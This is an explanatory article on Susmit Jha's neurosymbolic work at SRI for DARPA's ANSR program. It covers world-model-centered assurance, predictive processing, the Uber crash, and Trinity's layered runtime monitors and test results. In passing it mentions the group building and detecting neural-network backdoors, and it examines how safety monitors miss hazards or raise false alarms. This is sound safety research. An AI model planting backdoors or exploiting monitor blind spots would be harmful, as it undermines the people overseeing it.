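# Susmit Jha's neurosymbolic research at SRI and DARPA's ANSR program

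## Jha's group at SRI and what DARPA's ANSR program asked for

Susmit Jha is a computer scientist who works on making artificial intelligence reliable enough for uses where mistakes can kill people. Until August 2025 he led the Neuro-symbolic Computing and Intelligence group at SRI International, a nonprofit research institute in California. He then moved to the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-range research for the US military. At SRI, his group combined its ideas in Trinity, a system it built for DARPA's Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR) program.

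One problem ANSR set out to fix is that neural networks can be confidently wrong about unfamiliar inputs. A network learns to recognize things from examples and usually does well on pictures that resemble them. But if a picture shows something different, such as a truck half hidden under a camouflage net, the network may label the truck a bush with great confidence. In *Towards Scalable, Trustworthy, and Collaborative AI*, a talk at an SRI summer school, Jha said that both large and small networks have this weakness. Their stated confidence on out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike the training data, is a poor guide to whether they are right.

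An older way to build autonomous machines is to write the rules by hand, such as "if an obstacle is closer than ten meters, stop." Anyone can read such a rule, and software can work out what follows from it in every case it covers. But applying the rule requires knowing where the obstacles are, and a camera supplies only a grid of colored dots. Handwritten rules also never cover every situation. DARPA's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)* (2022), the call for proposals that opened the program, uses Cyc as a cautionary example. Cyc, a long-running attempt to write down common sense, holds tens of millions of rules and still falls short on many real tasks.

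A neurosymbolic system combines neural networks, which learn from data, with explicit symbols, rules or programs. In a simple version, the network turns a camera image into symbols that engineers can inspect, such as "truck, 40 meters away, heading north", and the system then uses rules to reason about the truck.

They are inspecting for assurance, which means confidence, justified by evidence and argument, that a system will behave as claimed in a stated setting. The evidence might be a mathematical proof, many simulations, test flights, or a mixture. Grosof (2026), in *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)*, the slides for a separate DARPA program, uses the word more narrowly. He equates assurance with verifiability plus strong explainability, and wants an automatic proof behind each of a system's answers. ANSR took the broader meaning, and it is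 hard to see how a program about cameras in city streets could have done otherwise, since nobody can write down in logic what a pedestrian looks like.

### From program synthesis to DARPA

Jha had been combining learning with logic since graduate school. His 2011 doctoral thesis at the University of California, Berkeley, dealt with program synthesis, in which a computer writes a program to meet a given requirement. His personal academic page, *Susmit Jha*, lists the title as *Automated Synthesis Using Structurally Constrained Induction and Deduction*. Induction here means guessing a general program from examples, and deduction means using logic to establish what a candidate program does. The structural constraint limits the form a program may take, which keeps the search manageable. In 2020 the International Conference on Software Engineering gave Jha's synthesis work its award for the most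 influential paper from ten years earlier.

Jha worked at Intel from 2012 to 2014 and at United Technologies' research center in Berkeley for the next two years, then joined SRI in October 2016. According to SRI, he led a team there in Assured Autonomy, an earlier DARPA program, with MIT and Caltech as subcontractors. Researchers in that program mostly left the neural network unchanged and built protections around it. These included tools to explore a machine's behavior before deployment, monitors to catch odd inputs while it runs, and recovery routines to take over when something goes wrong. Members of the SRI group also built and detected backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a network misbehave, and released a large dataset of computer-generated aircraft designs.

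In the summer school talk, Jha described opinions ranging from the view that AI is overhyped to the view that it is a revolution like nothing before, and said its impact probably depends on how people use it. He then asked whether there is a limit to how complex an idea one person can learn to understand, and to how large a team can grow and still be effective. He thinks AI will matter most by amplifying human ingenuity and making possible much larger collaborations than people can manage now. He has a stake in that view as a co-founder of P-1.ai, a start-up that aims to build a general-purpose AI engineer and has raised $23 million in seed funding.

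Susmit Jha joined DARPA's Information Innovation Office in August 2025, according to the agency's staff biography. His research there concerns generative AI that people can trust and steer, and groups of AI agents that they can control, in support of "multi-domain defense operations". The office had launched ANSR three years earlier, but the biography does not mention the program.

### The mission and the diagnosis

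In its June 2022 call for ANSR, DARPA wrote that the armed forces want highly autonomous systems to speed up missions, reduce soldiers' mental load and keep them farther from danger. The program's test was reconnaissance over a dense, busy city. At present a drone sends back video and a soldier does nearly everything else: telling adversaries from non-combatants, working out what the adversaries are doing, deciding where to look next, and steering the drone to keep it safe and hidden. Under ANSR the soldier would only mark out an area of interest. The machine would do the rest and build a "common operating picture", a shared and constantly updated account of who is where, which areas are dangerous and which routes are safe.

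The aim was to remove the human from most of the job, which seems slightly at odds with Jha's hopes for human collaboration.

The machine would also carry what DARPA called an "effects payload", to cut the time between spotting something and acting on it. In military usage, "effects" includes both weapons and gentler means such as jamming. A human "on the loop", a supervisor who watches the system and can intervene, would control whether the payload goes off. So the program was working toward a scout that can carry weapons, and whose judgment about who is a combatant could influence a decision to attack. DARPA concluded that such a machine needs strong guarantees on collision avoidance and mission performance. Mission performance presumably includes telling civilians from fighters, which is much harder to guarantee than collision avoidance because it isn't a matter of geometry.

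DARPA argued for a new kind of AI partly because Assured Autonomy and similar efforts had left problems unsolved. Better testing tools had made it quicker to find a network's defects, but the only known repair was to retrain the network, which may not remove the defect or help the network handle new situations. Monitors with a safe fallback prevent accidents, but a brittle network triggers them so often that the mission fails, as it would for a drone that landed whenever its camera picked up an unfamiliar shadow.

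DARPA suspected two causes of these failures, which it rightly presented as hypotheses. One was that networks cannot take in context and background knowledge, such as a map, the laws of motion or the rules of engagement. The other was that machine learning treats each data set as an independent input. Real observations are related because they have common causes. For example, a van that passes behind a building will normally come out on the other side, but a system that starts afresh with every image cannot use that fact.

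The call sketched how a hybrid might learn. Ordinary training adjusts a network's internal numbers in steps to fit the data better. ANSR's version would alternate those steps with a search for a combination of known building blocks, such as equations or small programs, that can reproduce the same data. The symbolic result and the network would together determine the next adjustment, and the cycle would repeat until the symbolic part stopped changing. Given a new input, the system would alternate between the two parts in a similar way until it reached an answer consistent with both. DARPA called this scheme notional and let bidders propose something else.

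The call cited two recent results as evidence that this could work. Anderson and colleagues had trained a controller in the form of a small, checkable program, which performed well in a familiar environment and did not crash in an unfamiliar one. Gothoskar and colleagues had used symbolic reasoning to correct a network's estimates of how objects sit in a scene, which in several cases raised accuracy 30 to 40 percent above the baseline. These results are encouraging, but each concerns a single narrow task, and both are far from unaided flight over a city.

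DARPA's call also described the industry's move to ever larger models as unsustainable and poorly suited to military users who are short of data and computing power. The point about computing power in the field may well be right, but the rest has held up poorly. Industry kept scaling, and the Pentagon became a customer. In the summer of 2025, its AI office gave OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million and then signed equivalent ones with Anthropic, Google and xAI, according to Forecast International's *Intelligent Partnership in War*. Even Trinity, SRI's answer to ANSR, uses large models. The group's project page, *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (DARPA)*, says Trinity combines foundation models (large networks trained on broad data), logic programming and generative AI.

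### How DARPA meant to judge success

ANSR defined a trustworthy system by three properties. The system is robust to disturbances devised by an adversary and to those that someone who knows the domain would expect. It is supported by an assurance framework that produces and analyzes different kinds of evidence to assess safety and risk. It is also predictable relative to some specification and to models of "fitness" (DARPA's quotation marks).

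DARPA divided the work into four technical areas:

- Algorithms and architectures: build the hybrid AI for perception, planning and control.
- Specification and assurance: establish where the AI meets its specification, and estimate the risk where nobody can establish that.
- Platforms and demonstration: supply the vehicle, the simulator, the data and the challenge problems.
- Assurance assays and evaluation: act as a red team, a group that attacks the system and the claims its builders make for it.

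In the assurance area, DARPA wanted analysts to identify the conditions under which they can show that a system meets its specification. It did not expect them to verify everything the system might do. These conditions make up an "assured region", with "regions of no-assurance" around it. Analysts would then try to make the assured region cover as much of the expected mission as possible, by changing the system or relaxing the specification, and quantify the remaining risk. Stating these limits is more honest than simply claiming the system is safe, but the value of doing so depends on whether the system can tell in flight which region it is in.

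The work was planned to run for 48 months. Phase 1, lasting 18 months, would test the pieces separately in simulation and gaming environments, with the hard parts of the problem removed. One experiment on safe maneuvering would assume perfect perception, and another on scene understanding would have a human guide the maneuvers. Phase 2, lasting 15 months, would combine the pieces and run the whole mission. Phase 3, also 15 months, would take the system to live exercises at military sites and collect soldiers' opinions of it.

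DARPA wanted robust systems that would lose less than 5 percent of their performance when evaluators changed the scenes from those used in training, for instance by varying which kinds of people and vehicles appeared and how they moved. It also wanted a tenfold improvement over existing baselines. It projected that the best available object recognition would reach 60 percent accuracy with a moderate amount of training data. Since 60 percent cannot rise tenfold, the goal for accuracy makes sense only as a cut in errors, from 40 percent to 4 percent.

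The 5 percent target limits how far performance falls when conditions change, so a system that is equally mediocre in familiar and new conditions would pass. Whether a system meets the target also depends on which variations the evaluators think of, and an enemy may think of others. DARPA conceded that trustworthiness is hard to quantify and left its measurement as a research question for the evaluation team.

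### SRI's share, and where the program stands

SRI puts its ANSR funding at $5.4 million and names Carnegie Mellon University, the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) and the US Military Academy as partners. Jha was the principal investigator. SRI's project description went further than DARPA's requirements by calling for a system "impenetrable to adversarial manipulation". No known method achieves that for learned perception, and the phrase is best read as publicity. SRI's more practical aims were for the system, Trinity, to work with several kinds of input, explain its decisions and report its confidence to users. The main idea for achieving these aims was to have Trinity predict its sensor readings and compare them with the actual readings.

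The teams DARPA chose became public in September 2023. DARPA's *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (2023) lists SRI under two of the four technical areas, algorithms and assurance. DARPA chose the company Systems & Technology Research to build the use cases and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory to do the testing.

DARPA's list gives institutions but not investigators, so it is less clear whether Jha's team held both of SRI's roles. The 2022 call allowed a single proposal to cover both algorithms and assurance, and every institution on the assurance list is also on the algorithms list, which would fit joint bids. SRI's accounts mention only one ANSR project, Jha's, so the same team probably did both, but SRI is a large institute and another of its groups could have held the assurance work. UCLA and Carnegie Mellon also appear on the algorithms list under their own names, and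 the list does not separate independent awards from partnerships.

Jha had close ties to ANSR's managers. DARPA (2022) introduced Sandeep Neema as the program's manager, and Alvaro Velasquez had taken over by the time DARPA announced the teams. Both co-wrote a 2023 paper with Jha on combining language models with a logical solver, and Neema, by then a former DARPA manager, is also listed with Jha among the people behind P-1.ai. These ties make testing by an outside laboratory more important.

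It is hard to say from outside how far ANSR has got. For budgeting purposes DARPA told bidders to assume a start on January 5, 2023. On that calendar Phase 1 would have ended in July 2024 and Phase 2 in October 2025, and the live demonstrations would finish in January 2027. The real schedule may have run later, given that DARPA announced the teams only in September 2023. The money suggests a program near its end. Forecast International, a defense market research firm, took these figures from the Pentagon's budget documents of June 2025:

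| Fiscal year | ANSR budget (US$ millions) |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 9.62 |
| 2024 | 14.0 |
| 2025 | 19.0 |
| 2026 | 4.0 |

The firm's analyst, Vincent Carchidi, attributed the drop in 2026 to a reshuffling of budget lines and said the program was also "likely" almost complete. The second reason is his inference, which DARPA does not appear to have confirmed. The four-year total is about $47 million, less than a quarter of the ceiling on OpenAI's contract. SRI's share is roughly 12 percent.

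DARPA is still interested in the subject. Its Information Innovation Office is now called the Information Processing Techniques Office, and a staff page reproduced by Granted AI, a site that collects funding opportunities, lists Jha among the office's program managers. DARPA's 2026 call for research ideas tasked the office with providing "trustworthy, understandable AI to warfighters" and reducing the risk that machines act against human interests. CLARA, a program that requires a proof for every answer, began recruiting in February 2026. As far as anyone has announced, it is not ANSR's successor. But Grosof describes the starting point much as DARPA did in 2022. He says machine learning has broad uses but is weak on assurance, while automated reasoning is the reverse, so at least one manager at the agency regards the problem as open.

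As of December 2026, there seems to be no public evaluation of ANSR. Neither DARPA nor the Johns Hopkins laboratory appears to have published results comparing any team's system with the 5 percent target, or said which phase the program is in or who manages it now. The laboratory may well have run such tests and reported the results privately, as is common in defense work. The public evidence on Trinity therefore seems to come only from papers and talks by the people who built it.

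## The case for assuring a system's model of the world

Trinity's central idea is to predict what the sensors will report and check the prediction. Jha, Rushby and Shankar (2020) proposed it in *Model-Centered Assurance For Autonomous Systems*, presented at a computer safety conference two years before DARPA's call for ANSR proposals. John Rushby and Natarajan Shankar worked with Jha in SRI's Computer Science Laboratory. The three wanted to know which part of a self-driving car engineers should examine to justify confidence that the car is safe.

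Test driving alone won't provide enough assurance that a self-driving car is safe. Estimates of the distance required range from hundreds of millions to tens of billions of miles. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain why these numbers are so large in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, an SRI report written in support of ANSR. If a system has run for a thousand hours without failing, and nobody knows anything else about it, the chance that it will run for another thousand without failing is only about even. Airliners must have no more than about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, and showing that by testing alone would take around 115,000 years. Regulators can certify airliners because engineers understand how the critical parts work, but nobody understands a large neural network that well.

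### From checking actions to checking the model

In this argument, an autonomous system has two parts, perception and action. Perception turns sensor data into a world model, the system's internal representation of its surroundings. A car's world model might list nearby objects with their sizes, speeds and likely intentions, and map which patches of road are occupied. The action software uses the world model to choose what the system does next.

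Choosing a good maneuver may require machine learning, but checking one is easier. Given a list of objects and their speeds, ordinary software can calculate whether a lane change could hit any of them, allowing for whatever the other drivers might do. Engineers know how to assure such software, so they can add a monitor that checks planned actions while the system runs and overrides any that are unsafe.

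But the monitor relies on the world model too. If a pedestrian is missing from the model, the monitor will approve a plan that would hit her. Jha and colleagues conclude that assurance should center on the model, because most of the remaining danger lies there. The case for this would be even stronger for ANSR's scout than for a car, because the scout's model would also include the judgment about who is a combatant.

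They require two things of the model. It has to use human terms, because the safety rules do. A monitor can't apply "don't hit a pedestrian" to a network's unnamed internal variables. The model must also be "safely approximate", which they define roughly like this:

*If an action is safe in the model, then it is safe in the world.*

The reverse need not be true. A model in which a mailbox is two feet wider than the real one is inaccurate, but it only stops the car from using free space. This standard is much easier to meet than accuracy. However, it does not limit caution, so a model with obstacles everywhere would meet it even though the car could never move.

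### Which model should the monitor use?

A monitor that uses the main system's model will also inherit that model's mistakes. A possible remedy is to give the monitor its own model, and Jha and colleagues consider two ways of doing this.

An independent monitor, such as automatic emergency braking, has its own sensors and makes little use of the main system's plan. It can be simple enough to assure by ordinary means, but its model of the world is crude and it will sometimes step in when it shouldn't. If the main system swings wide to give a cyclist room, a lane-keeping monitor could treat this as drifting and steer the car back toward the cyclist. The three authors want independent monitors for last-second protection and for checking that the car is in conditions it was designed for, such as a freeway in daylight, but they don't want the whole safety case to rest on these monitors.

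An integrated monitor examines the main system's plan several steps ahead, so it needs a much more detailed model of the world. If engineers build that model with conventional software, it will probably be less accurate than the main system's learned model, since otherwise the car wouldn't need learned perception. The monitor will then raise false alarms. If they build it with machine learning, they still have to assure a learned model, and this second model will probably get less money and testing than the first.

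So Jha and colleagues let the monitor use the main model, or a variant built from mostly the same sensors and software, and focus on keeping that model accurate. This is a reasonable choice, but it relies heavily on the method for catching the model's mistakes.

### Predicting what the sensors will report

Perception software usually works backward, from an image to the objects that caused it. This is hard because different scenes can produce the same image. It is also fragile, since changing a few pixels can be enough to change a network's answer. Predictive processing works forward, from the objects to the image:

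1. The system builds a first world model from sensor data in the usual way.
2. It projects the model a moment into the future.
3. From the projection, it predicts what each sensor's software will report. The authors suggest predicting detected objects, such as "van, 40 meters ahead", and not individual pixels.
4. It compares the prediction with the actual report. The difference is the prediction error.
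5. If the error is small, the system adjusts the model slightly and repeats the cycle. If the error is large, it treats the mismatch as a "surprise" and investigates.

Prediction also makes sensor data easier to interpret. Software can use the last position of the lane markings to find them again, even if they are scuffed. When the data doesn't show whether an object is a bicycle or a pedestrian, the system can keep both possibilities and check which one better predicts the object's movement, because bicycles tend to move with the traffic and pedestrians tend to cross it.

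Jha and colleagues compare all this to a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking things like aircraft. The filter combines a prediction with a sensor reading and gives more weight to whichever is more reliable:

*new estimate = prediction + K × (reading − prediction), where K = P / (P + R)*

P is the variance (the squared uncertainty) of the prediction, and R is the variance of the reading. Suppose the model predicts a van at 40 meters with a variance of 1, and the radar reads 43 meters with a variance of 4. Then K is 0.2 and the new estimate is 40.6 meters. The typical gap between prediction and reading is the square root of P + R, about 2.2 meters, so a 3-meter gap is not unusual, but a 20-meter gap would be.

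Predictive processing extends this from numbers to properties such as an object's type and intent, which is harder. A filter can settle on a distance between 40 and 43 meters, but no object type lies halfway between a van and a bicycle. The 2020 paper doesn't specify how to measure errors in these properties, or how large an error must be to count as a surprise.

### What the system does with a surprise

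A slower level of software deals with surprises, using explicit knowledge and reasoning. Jha and colleagues liken the two levels to fast and slow thinking in humans, though they justify the design on engineering grounds. The slower level can respond in three ways:

- Adjust the sensors. If one camera disagrees with everything else, the system can ignore it for a while. In fog, it can infer where the lanes are from the movements of nearby cars.
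- Adjust the model. If many sensors disagree with the prediction, the world has probably changed in an unexpected way, and the system revises the model or rebuilds it from scratch.
- Adjust the world. If the sun is dazzling the cameras, the car can change lanes to get into the shade of a truck.

The main example is a van on a freeway with a bicycle painted on its rear. From a distance, the camera software correctly labels it a van. As the car gets closer, the painting becomes clearer and the label changes to "bicycle". The model predicted a van, so the new label is a surprise. The slower level uses the rule that bicycles are not allowed on freeways to infer that the object must still be a van, and leaves the model as it was.

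The slower level also tries to prevent surprises. If a truck blocks the view, the slower level adds a "ghost" to the model, a hypothetical, low-probability vehicle behind the truck. The car then avoids any move that would be dangerous if that vehicle were real, so it is ready whether or not one appears when the truck moves away.

### The Uber crash

On March 18, 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test self-driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but that the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

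| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's way |
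| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly ahead |

Whenever the software changed its label for the pedestrian, it stopped using its record of where she had been. It treated her as a new object with no history each time, so it never detected that she was walking steadily across the road. By the time it predicted a collision, 1.2 seconds before impact, avoiding her would have taken harder braking than Uber allowed. The software then waited one second before braking, a delay Uber had added out of concern about false alarms. The human driver, who was supposed to take over, had been looking down.

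Jha and colleagues blame a world model that held too little information and a way of combining sensor data that ignored what the model already contained. Under their design, the system would treat a change of label as an error to explain and would have no reason to forget the woman's earlier positions. It would probably have predicted her path in time.

But simpler measures might also have saved her. After the crash, according to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its label changes. Uber replayed the crash data through software with this and other changes, and reported that the car would have started braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming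 its sensors worked perfectly. In these simulations, the emergency braking avoided her 17 times and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph the other three times.

The crash is good evidence against discarding information already in a model, but weaker evidence for the whole two-level design, because a crude independent monitor might have been enough.

### Hazards that never cause a surprise

The most serious problem with Jha and colleagues' approach is that the system checks its perception using that same perception. They give the example of a car whose detector misses red cars. The system builds a model without red cars, predicts that it will detect none, and detects none, so the prediction errors stay small until the car hits one.

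The blindness would sometimes be noticeable. They point out that an overturned truck can cause a surprise even if the detector fails to recognize it, because it hides vehicles that the model predicted would be visible. A red car could cause a surprise in the same way, but not on an empty road, where it hides nothing the model predicted.

They propose finding such faults before the car goes into service. Engineers create a simulated world, feed pictures of it to the perception software, and compare the resulting model with the world they created. A few million simulated miles, some with rain and fog, could in their view give reasonable assurance. This is far fewer than the billions mentioned earlier because the engineers are looking for broad, recurring faults rather than freak events.

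This should work for red cars if the simulator draws them realistically. A detector might recognize simulated red paint but miss real red paint in low evening sun. The simulated world also contains only what its designers thought to include. The NTSB found that the design of Uber's system did not account for jaywalkers, and a team that leaves jaywalkers out of its software may well leave them out of its simulator.

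Using several kinds of sensor helps if they don't all fail on the same objects. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who included predictive processing in a set of safety-argument templates for Britain's defense laboratory, calculated that if five independent sensors are each right 90 percent of the time, a majority vote among them is right 99.1 percent of the time. But if they all fail on the same objects, the vote is no better than a single sensor. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that this could happen with any object missing from the training data, and they want evidence that the sensors fail independently. Rushby (2021), in *Model-Centered Assurance for Safe Autonomy*, suggested building a second model in a deliberately different way and regularly swapping it with the first. That might expose some shared faults, though it brings back the expense of a second learned model.

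Engineers can calibrate a system so that when it gives a hazard a 10 percent chance, the hazard is there about 10 percent of the time. But Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems*, argue that calibration cannot recover a hazard that the model doesn't represent at all. If a model's only categories are "vehicle" and "bicycle", adjusting their probabilities won't make it predict a person crossing in the middle of the block. They also argue that training a model to predict the most likely future can make this worse, since a child stepping out from behind a parked van is unlikely but matters more than anything else in the scene.

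Their criticism applies only partly to the 2020 design. The system can be surprised by something it has no name for, such as the overturned truck, but it can't prepare for it. It can add a ghost only for a kind of hazard that someone has thought of, and for a car at 45 mph a surprise may come too late.

### When reasoning removes a hazard

Jha and colleagues also claim that the slower level never makes the model less cautious, so mistakes in its reasoning can't make the car less safe. The claim holds for ghosts but not for the painted bicycle.

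Suppose the system allows an action only if it is safe under every possibility in the model. Adding a possibility, such as a hidden car, can then only shorten the list of allowed actions, and removing one can only lengthen it. When the slower level rules out a bicycle as the object ahead, it removes a possibility, and the car may now do things that would endanger a cyclist. This is dangerous if the rule behind that decision has an exception. The paper mentions in passing that some freeways do allow bicycles, but sets the matter aside to keep the example simple. Yet its safety argument lists the van example among the activities that "can only enhance" safety.

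The Uber crash shows how this could go wrong. Signs on the median prohibited pedestrians from crossing where the woman crossed. A system that used the rules of the road to identify objects could have classified her as something other than a pedestrian, by the same reasoning that changes the bicycle's label back to "van".

Later versions of the argument are more careful. Rushby wrote in slides from 2021 that the slower level "generally" increases the model's uncertainty. Jha, Rushby and Shankar used "typically" in *Model-Centered Assurance For Autonomous Systems* (2022), the slides for a later talk. Neither set of slides covers what to do when the slower level doesn't increase uncertainty.

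In *A Safety Assurable Human-Inspired Perception Architecture*, Salay and Czarnecki (2022) offer a better way to handle the bicycle. They describe the 2020 paper as the closest work to their own two-level design. In one example, a network gives a person walking a bicycle a 55 percent chance of being a cyclist, 40 percent of being a pedestrian and 5 percent of being a car. The system keeps the smallest set of labels that adds up to at least 95 percent, here cyclist and pedestrian, and looks for an action that is safe for both. If the percentages are well calibrated, that action will be safe at least 95 percent of the time. Sometimes no such action exists, and 95 percent is far too low for driving, but the system doesn't have to rely on a single label. They also suggest using forms of logic that allow for exceptions.

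The painted van is even simpler to handle, because the world model already contains its speed. Something that has been travelling at 65 mph for the last minute is not a bicycle, regardless of local law.

Caution can also be dangerous. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) note in *Models are Central to AI Assurance* that needless emergency braking can cause a rear-end collision. If a car adds so many ghosts that no action looks safe, it still has to act.

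### What became of the argument

Researchers have adopted the idea of centering assurance on the world model more readily than the method for keeping that model accurate. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) also want an explicit model in human terms, which engineers can use for testing, proofs and monitoring the system as it runs. But they warn against treating it as "unquestionable ground truth", because errors in perception carry over into the symbols. They want the perception software to report "unknown" instead of its best guess when it is operating outside the conditions it was built for. That would be a useful addition to the 2020 design, since a monitor can act cautiously around an unknown object, provided it doesn't treat the object as stationary, as Uber's software did.

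Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, makes the broader objection that predicting well and being safe are different goals. A model may predict traffic very well and still contain nothing about the conditions the car's safety case depends on, such as how far its sensors can see. Low prediction error on a clear day doesn't show that the car will be safe when visibility drops.

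Rushby has become more cautious about how soon the method will be ready. In their workshop paper, Bloomfield and Rushby still recommend the two-level design but treat predictive processing as a possible long-term route to models that engineers can assure. For the near term, they propose several layers of guards. For example, the main system might classify an object ahead as a cardboard box and plan to drive over it. A second system with a simpler learned model would detect a possible obstacle and change lanes early, and plain emergency braking would remain as the last resort. The emergency braking is a return to the crude independent monitor, and the second system is meant to keep it from triggering too often.

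The 2020 paper contains no test results. Jha and colleagues called it "purely conceptual" and thanked the reviewers for accepting it without mathematics or a case study. They also left open how to show that surprises always occur when they should, and suggested finding out by deliberately introducing faults in simulation. In slides two years later, Jha and colleagues still listed experimental validation as something the approach needed, and added that Jha's group now had some.

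## How Trinity uses context to check perception, and how well it works

Trinity is the Jha group's attempt to build the kind of perception that the 2020 paper described. It has three levels. Each higher level takes in more of the scene than the one below it and predicts what that lower level should report. *Lightning Talk* (Jha, 2023), a two-page paper for a design-automation conference, described the output as a world model of entities, activities and complex events. A truck is an entity, driving north is an activity, and a convoy leaving a depot might be a complex event.

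### The three layers

In the version that Jha presented at the SRI summer school in 2025, the layers from bottom to top are:

1. A neural layer that recognizes entities in the sensor data. It uses generative classifiers, which learn what each class looks like and can therefore register that an input fits none of them. An ordinary classifier only learns to tell the classes apart.
2. A middle layer of large multimodal models, which are foundation models that handle images as well as text. This layer works out what the entities are doing.
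3. A symbolic layer of logic programs, which combines the activities with background knowledge and the mission's rules to work out the overall situation.

The symbolic layer, at the top, uses the situation to predict how entities will move and behave. The middle layer uses their behavior to predict which entities the neural layer below should find. Each layer passes errors up to the one above, serving as a kind of sensor for it.

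Suppose five trucks are driving through a city and the fourth is under a camouflage net. The neural layer labels the fourth truck a bush. The middle layer has been tracking the convoy and predicts a truck at that spot, and the symbolic layer contains a rule that bushes don't travel along roads. The mismatch is a surprise, so Trinity should lower its confidence in "bush" and look again.

Jha has put the foundation model in different places at different times. The design in his June 2022 slides, *Building Trustworthy, Resilient and Interpretable AI*, had no foundation model. It had a recognition network at the bottom, a generative model above it and a graph network on top, with a module alongside them for learning logical rules. The 2023 paper put large language models in the highest layer. In an article by SRI, Jha described the neural half of the system as "based on large language models".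 By 2025, the foundation models were in the middle.

If a language model sits at the top of Trinity, the part that interprets the mission is also the part that engineers can least inspect, so the 2025 arrangement looks like an improvement for assurance.

### Measuring disagreement

The 2020 paper left open how to measure a disagreement about what type of thing an object is. Jha's later answer is that each layer should output a probability for every label, instead of a single decision. Trinity can then compare the two sets of probabilities. One standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

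*D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) × ln [P(x) / Q(x)]*

P and Q are the two layers' distributions, and the sum runs over all the labels. The result is zero if the distributions match and grows the more they differ.

If the neural layer gives "bush" 95 percent and "truck" 5 percent, and the middle layer gives the reverse, the divergence is 0.95 × ln 19 + 0.05 × ln (1/19), or about 2.65. If the layers are split 55–45 and 45–55 instead, it is about 0.02. The layers' top labels differ in both cases, so a system that compared only those labels would treat the cases alike, even though the probabilities barely differ in the second.

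KL divergence becomes infinite if Q gives zero probability to a label that has nonzero probability under P, and it ignores how similar two labels are. Jha's slides also mention the Wasserstein distance, which is the least effort needed to turn one distribution into the other by moving probability between labels. Designers can count moving probability from "truck" to "pedestrian" as more effort than moving it from "truck" to "van". Both measures depend on the layers' probabilities being realistic, which is hard to achieve with neural networks.

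### The 2022 monitor

*Runtime Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks Using Top-Down Context Models*, a 2022 paper by Roy, Cobb, Jha and colleagues, gives the fullest description of working layers. The researchers kept an ordinary recognition network and added two layers of checks above it.

The first layer checks whether an input looks like the training examples of the class the network chose. It measures how far the network's internal features are from the average for that class, and does the same for the attributions, which estimate how much each feature contributed to the decision. The second measurement is meant to catch cases where the network picks a plausible label for an odd reason.

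Roy and colleagues tested this layer on small images, for example by showing house numbers to a network trained on animals and vehicles. When set to accept 95 percent of familiar images, the layer rejected between 84 and 98 percent of unfamiliar ones. It did better than the best of three older methods in three of five comparisons and worse in the other two.

They set each measurement's operating limit so that 5 percent of the training images exceed it. The monitor flags an image if either measurement is over its limit, so it would flag between 5 and 10 percent of ordinary images. That is a high rate for a drone that has to label objects many times a second, and DARPA had complained about this kind of oversensitive monitor.

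The second layer is a graph network, which represents each object in a scene as a point connected to the others. It calculates how likely one object's label is, given the labels of all the others. An elephant among sofas and televisions would get a low probability.

Roy and colleagues tested the two layers separately, on different tasks. They used surprise only to decide when to distrust the network, and left continuous learning from surprise to future work. So these experiments support two of Trinity's components but don't test the loop that is supposed to connect them.

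### Recognizing half-hidden objects

Jha's main evidence that context helps comes from nuScenes, a public collection of driving scenes from Boston and Singapore. It contains 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each, in which people have marked the objects with boxes. The task was to assign each object to one of six classes, first as it appeared and then with 30 or 50 percent of it hidden. The baseline was a ResNet, a standard image-recognition network. These are the percentages that each system got right:

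| Class | Share of objects | ResNet, nothing hidden | ResNet, half hidden | Trinity, nothing hidden | Trinity, half hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 88.65 | 79.17 | 95.51 | 93.13 |
| Car | 43.62 | 92.59 | 87.33 | 97.13 | 94.17 |
| Movable object | 22.05 | 90.69 | 67.95 | 98.62 | 96.34 |
| Human | 19.46 | 92.44 | 94.93 | 98.38 | 97.53 |
| Truck | 12.70 | 69.74 | 58.94 | 82.17 | 82.10 |
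| Motorcycle | 1.11 | 61.31 | 12.48 | 73.37 | 64.88 |
| Bicycle | 1.04 | 57.24 | 2.36 | 66.25 | 31.36 |

With half of each object hidden, Trinity makes about a third as many mistakes as the ResNet, and its performance on trucks barely drops. Context helps here because the rest of the street is still visible.

But Trinity's accuracy on bicycles falls by more than half when they are half hidden. This takes less than 0.4 points off its overall accuracy because bicycles make up only 1 percent of the objects. Even if Trinity had mislabeled every half-hidden bicycle, its overall accuracy would have been only about another third of a point lower. The drop is sudden, since Trinity still labeled 66.66 percent of bicycles correctly with 30 percent hidden. Perhaps context can't do much for a class that is rare in training and appears in the same places as pedestrians and motorcycles.

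Jha's table gives only the share of correct answers, so it doesn't show what the other 69 percent of bicycles were mistaken for. That matters a great deal for a car, because mistaking a bicycle for a motorcycle may be harmless, but mistaking it for a traffic cone would repeat Uber's error. ANSR's scout would have a similar problem, because the vehicles it most needs to find are presumably rare compared with the city's vans.

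The figures also predate the ANSR project. They appear in Jha's slides from June 2022, the month DARPA opened the program. Jha already used the name Trinity in those slides, but described the test as a test of the graph network's robustness. In 2025, Jha showed the same numbers beside the diagram with multimodal models and logic programming, though the test involved neither.

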